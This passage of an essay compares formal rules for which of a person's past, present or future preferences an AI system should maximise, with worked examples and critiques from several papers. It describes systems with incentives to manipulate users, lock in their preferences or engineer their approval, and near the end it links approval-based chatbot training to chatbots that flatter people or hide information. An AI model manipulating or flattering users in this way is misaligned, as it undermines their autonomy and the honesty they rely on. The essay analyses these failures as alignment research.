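These philosophers can leave part of the answer to the person who is choosing, but engineers have to write down which scores a system should maximise, including when its actions change the person who gives them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing these scores. In the table, *R*(*t*, *s*) is the score that self *s* gives to what happens at step *t*. The person starts as *s*₀, is *s*ₜ at step *t* and ends as *s*ₙ. The system chooses the plan with the highest expected total.

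| Whose evaluation | Rule | Formula | Idea | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self of the moment | Real-time | Σₜ *R*(*t*, *s*ₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Self of the moment | Myopic | *R*(*t*, *s*ₜ), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future gains nothing by changing it | Still allows quick harmful influence, and makes the system less capable |
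| Self of the moment | Constrained real-time | Σₜ *R*(*t*, *s*ₜ), using only plans that leave preferences to develop as they would under inaction | No influence at all | Excludes good influence too, and may leave little to do |
| Final self | Final | Σₜ *R*(*t*, *s*ₙ) | People judge best in hindsight | Leaves the system free to produce an approving judge |
| Initial self | Initial | Σₜ *R*(*t*, *s*₀) | If later preferences don't count, there is no gain in changing them | Locks people in, and can still change them |
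| Self without the system | Natural shifts | Σₜ Σₛ Pr(*s*ₜ = *s* under inaction) × *R*(*t*, *s*) | People may grow, but unaided | Can't improve on unaided growth, and can still change people |
| Privileged self | Privileged | Σₜ *R*(*t*, *p*), where *p* is the chosen self | One self judges correctly | Somebody has to choose *p*, and the system can still change people |
| All reachable selves | ParetoUD | A best plan among those where, for every *s*, Σₜ *R*(*t*, *s*) is at least as high as under inaction | Help that no self could object to | Often permits only inaction |

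The real-time rule can favour a change that every self opposes. In one of the paper's examples, the original self gives 5 points to each step of being left alone and 0 to each step of being influenced, while the changed self gives 25 and 20, so both prefer being left alone. Leaving the person alone for ten steps scores 50 points. Influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the tenth scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the changed self gives higher scores to both options.

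Under the initial rule, a system can prevent people from discovering anything new. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking game in which doing a task makes a player like it more. A player who starts by caring only about delivering plates picks up an onion because it is on her way. A robot that maximises her initial preferences has an incentive to block her, since she might come to enjoy the onions. An assistant that follows Ana's January preferences might hide a choir from her for the same reason. Asking people again at intervals may not help, because someone the system has kept from changing may repeat her old answer.

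The best-known proposal for a privileged self is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal is appealing because nobody has to write a list of values in advance and risk making today's mistakes permanent.

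Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can put a real person into such an ideal state and ask her what she wants. The starting point matters here too. If January Ana and June Ana would still disagree after unlimited knowledge and thought, the system has no agreement to act on.

### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Several rules in the table can lead a system to change people even when the rule seems to remove any reason to do so. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and would rate every further step of that life −10.

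Under the initial rule, the assistant pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there because only his original preference counts, even though satisfying that preference makes him lose it. The myopic rule has the same result, and so does the natural-shifts rule, since Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone. Under the privileged rule, the result depends on whether the designers choose the ambitious Derek or the unhappy one.

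The final rule produces the strangest plan, in which the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops pushing him. He then longs to be a poet again, and he approves of all the years he hated while he was living them. This weakens the usual reason for trusting hindsight, that it corrects earlier errors, because the assistant has chosen which Derek will look back.

Under the real-time, constrained and ParetoUD rules, the assistant leaves Derek alone, which Carroll and colleagues consider acceptable. They concede that readers may disagree, and Derek might disagree too. He said he wanted poetry even if it made him unhappy, and Paul would let him choose to find out what such a life is like. If he has understood that he would be unhappy, an assistant that never encourages him for that reason is also overruling him.

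### Why unanimity often permits only inaction

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which is based on the idea that a system shouldn't leave any version of a person worse off than if it had done nothing. A plan has "unambiguous desirability" (UD) if every self the system could bring about rates it at least as high as inaction. "Pareto" means that the system chooses one of these plans that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

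In a favourable case, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but either way would consider staying stuck the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Agreement of this kind is rare, and one dissenting self can block a plan. Suppose that if Ana's assistant does nothing, she will have dinner with friends. The evening class would raise June Ana's score from 3.1 to 5.3 but lower January Ana's from 5.9 to 5.7, so the assistant may not suggest it. A loss of 0.2 to one self blocks a gain of 2.2 to another because the rule doesn't compare scores between selves. Avoiding these comparisons is a major advantage over Pettigrew's weighted average, which requires them, but it also makes the rule very cautious.

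The problem gets worse as systems become more powerful, because every self a system could bring about has a veto, even if it never does so. An assistant that could turn Ana into a hermit, a gambler or a devotee of the app would need all of these possible selves to accept its plan, which leaves it fewer ways to help her.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticise ParetoUD for this reason in *Constructive Alignment*. Inaction always qualifies under the rule because it can't be worse than itself. They say it qualifies because it leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but people also change when a system does nothing. Their practical complaint still holds, and Carroll and colleagues also describe the rule as conservative.

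Requiring unanimity can also permit too much. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, an assistant can get him to aim for three and so drink two. Every version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one, so ParetoUD allows this influence. The anxious Charlie suffers from his anxiety in both outcomes he compares, so the rule never counts the harm of making him anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

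### What counts as doing nothing

Three of the eight rules depend on the inaction baseline, so changing it can change which plans are acceptable. If Ana would otherwise spend the evening on her phone, with no company and 1 unit of craft, January Ana scores that evening 0.3 and June Ana scores it 0.7. The dinner, the workshop and the class all become permissible, and ParetoUD doesn't choose among them.

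For a recommender that chooses between clickbait and honest news, Carroll and colleagues count showing the news as doing nothing, because a system ranking by upvotes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A company could as easily argue that its users would otherwise be on a rival's worse app, so almost anything it does counts as an improvement. The result also depends on the starting date. Switching off Ana's app in June leaves her with her June preferences, while supposing she never installed it gives her January ones.

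Even a clear baseline might be a bad standard. Kanwal and Tran point out that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor, not no teaching at all. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences are tied to addiction, violence or discrimination. Someone developing a gambling addiction will probably get worse if left alone, and an assistant that let this happen would hardly be respecting her.

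### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how. The system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being, but may use only plans that stay within those limits. Three of them concern preferences directly:

- **Inner coherence:** Σₜ γᵗ*C*ₜ ≤ ε, where *C*ₜ is the conflict at step *t* between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later conflict count for less.
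- **Reflective endorsement:** *G*(*τ*; *s*ₙ) ≤ ε′, where *τ* is everything that happened and *G* is how dissatisfied the person is with it at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** Σₜ Δₜ ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, where Δₜ is the distance between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline.

They also propose that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and should keep more of people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

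The first limit makes good sense for Ana at midnight, when what she wants right then conflicts with her values. But a system could reduce that conflict either by helping her stop watching or by making her care less about friends and sleep. Both changes count as improvements under the formula, which a person with no ideals would satisfy perfectly.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formulas for bounded influence don't quite do this. Δₜ measures how far Ana is from the baseline at a given moment, so she could move the whole permitted distance in one step. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

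The cumulative limit has a different problem because it adds up the distance at every step. If the distance is measured by Ana's weight for craft, using invented figures, a shift of 0.4 that lasts a week adds up to 2.8, while a shift of 0.01 that lasts a thousand nights adds up to 10. A budget of 5 would allow the first and forbid the second, even if the second were a small and lasting benefit. The formula also compares averages. If a system were equally likely to raise or lower Ana's weight for craft by 0.2, her expected weight would stay the same and the measured influence would be zero.

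Engineers could repair these faults, but supplying the quantities in the formulas would be harder. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction and distance, how much of each to tolerate, and which baseline to use. They present these as research questions and fairly call the model a sketch. But nobody can yet check whether a real feed stays within the limits, and a company that chose its own measures could probably show that its feed did.

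### When the system helped to produce the judge

The second limit, reflective endorsement, seems the most natural test of a change, since parents, teachers and doctors all hope that people will thank them later. But a system that shapes Ana until June also helps to shape her later verdict. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the same difficulty about nudges in *'As Judged By Themselves'* (2019). Sunstein had long held that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves, but this standard gives no single answer when the nudge changes their judgment.

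Endorsement is weaker evidence that a change was good when people would often endorse a bad change too. Suppose we initially think a change is as likely to be good as bad, and that 95% of people endorse good changes of this kind. If only 20% endorse bad ones, Ana's approval raises the probability that her change was good from 50% to about 83%. If a system is so effective at shaping what people want that 90% endorse bad ones too, her approval raises it only to 51%. Regret would then be much more informative than approval, because it would lower the probability to 33%.

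It is hard to find out how many people endorse bad changes, because we need a way to recognise a bad change other than asking the person who has changed. We have one for debt and liver disease, so a company could check whether its users' satisfaction correlates with either. We have no comparable way to tell whether an evening with a chair is worse than an evening with friends, and people most need to rely on later endorsement for preferences of this sort.

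The later verdict would be more trustworthy if Ana spent a month away from the app, if friends who don't use it questioned her, or if January Ana had said which kinds of change she would welcome. A strict limit on the system's influence would also help, because the system could then do less to shape the person giving the verdict. But none of these measures answers the regress argument. And if January Ana sets the conditions, the system can't help her towards any change she was too narrow-minded to welcome.

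So later endorsement can count as evidence, but producing it shouldn't be a system's goal. If designers reward a system for users' approval at the end, they reward every way of getting it, including the one in Derek's case. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers already resembles the final rule, and that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them.

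### What a good assistant would do

The second response is to stop asking which self's preferences a system should maximise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a system should follow the norms of its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. If a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending that one is best. It puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, allows for those values to change, and won't help her harm others.

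Human assistants manage something like this without a theory of personal identity. If Alice had given her instruction to a sensible friend, he might remind her of it, ask what had changed, and suggest that she wait until tomorrow, all without deciding which Alice was the real one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for the same reason. Similarly, people hold elections even though no voting system satisfies every reasonable requirement.

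The norms for a video feed are less clear. If the feed is like a librarian, it should help Ana find what she came for. If it is like an entertainer, it may try to keep her watching, and if it is like a shopkeeper, it may put tempting clips where she will notice them. Companies will prefer the roles with looser norms. The ideal of the assistant also leaves part of the original question open, because it allows acceptable changes in values and forbids manipulation without fully specifying how to tell them apart. This hardly matters in clear cases, such as lying to Alice about her health, but it does matter in less clear ones, such as six months of furniture clips.

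*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also contains a technical idea that could support such norms. A system that earns more reward in some situations than in others has an incentive to steer its user towards those situations, for instance by persuading her to give easier instructions. The paper suggests building systems that rank outcomes only within a situation and have no preference between situations. Such a system would try to serve Ana whatever her preferences were, but would gain nothing by making her easier to serve. It could still change her by accident, and it would have no reason to prevent a change that was bad for her. The paper says it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

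### Richer records of what people value

The third response attributes the conflict partly to how little information a preference contains. The preference "workshop over dinner" leaves out what Ana sees in either. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues for "thick" models of value, which would represent the reasons, norms and relationships behind people's choices and separate lasting values from passing wants. It proposes using these models in institutions such as markets and regulators as well as in AI systems.

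A thick record might include that Ana values being there when a friend needs her, and that in craft she values patience and making things that last. A system could use this record to identify that the evening class serves both sets of values, while watching other people restore chairs until one in the morning serves neither very well. Some of the apparent conflict between January and June would turn out to be between two activities rather than two values.

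Kanwal and Tran object that *Full-Stack Alignment* describes what coherence should look like but gives no mechanism for training or controlling a system to achieve it. An earlier experiment suggests how part of such a mechanism could work. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what they thought was important in difficult situations. Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and said whether those people had become wiser.

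With this method, people judge the change itself, which none of the eight rules has them do directly. Carroll and colleagues call this omission a limitation of their own model, and think that letting people evaluate changes explicitly might better capture which influences are legitimate. Ana could then say that she doesn't mind coming to love a craft, but does mind an app keeping her up at night to make that happen. Other people's views of such changes would also provide a check that doesn't depend on June Ana's standards.

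The check is only as independent as the people who provide it, and a chatbot that interviews someone about her values may influence what she says. More detail also won't always reconcile a person's earlier and later preferences. If Ana explains fully in January what friendship means to her, and explains just as fully in June why she would now rather work alone, a system will have a more accurate picture of both preferences but may still have to act against one of them.
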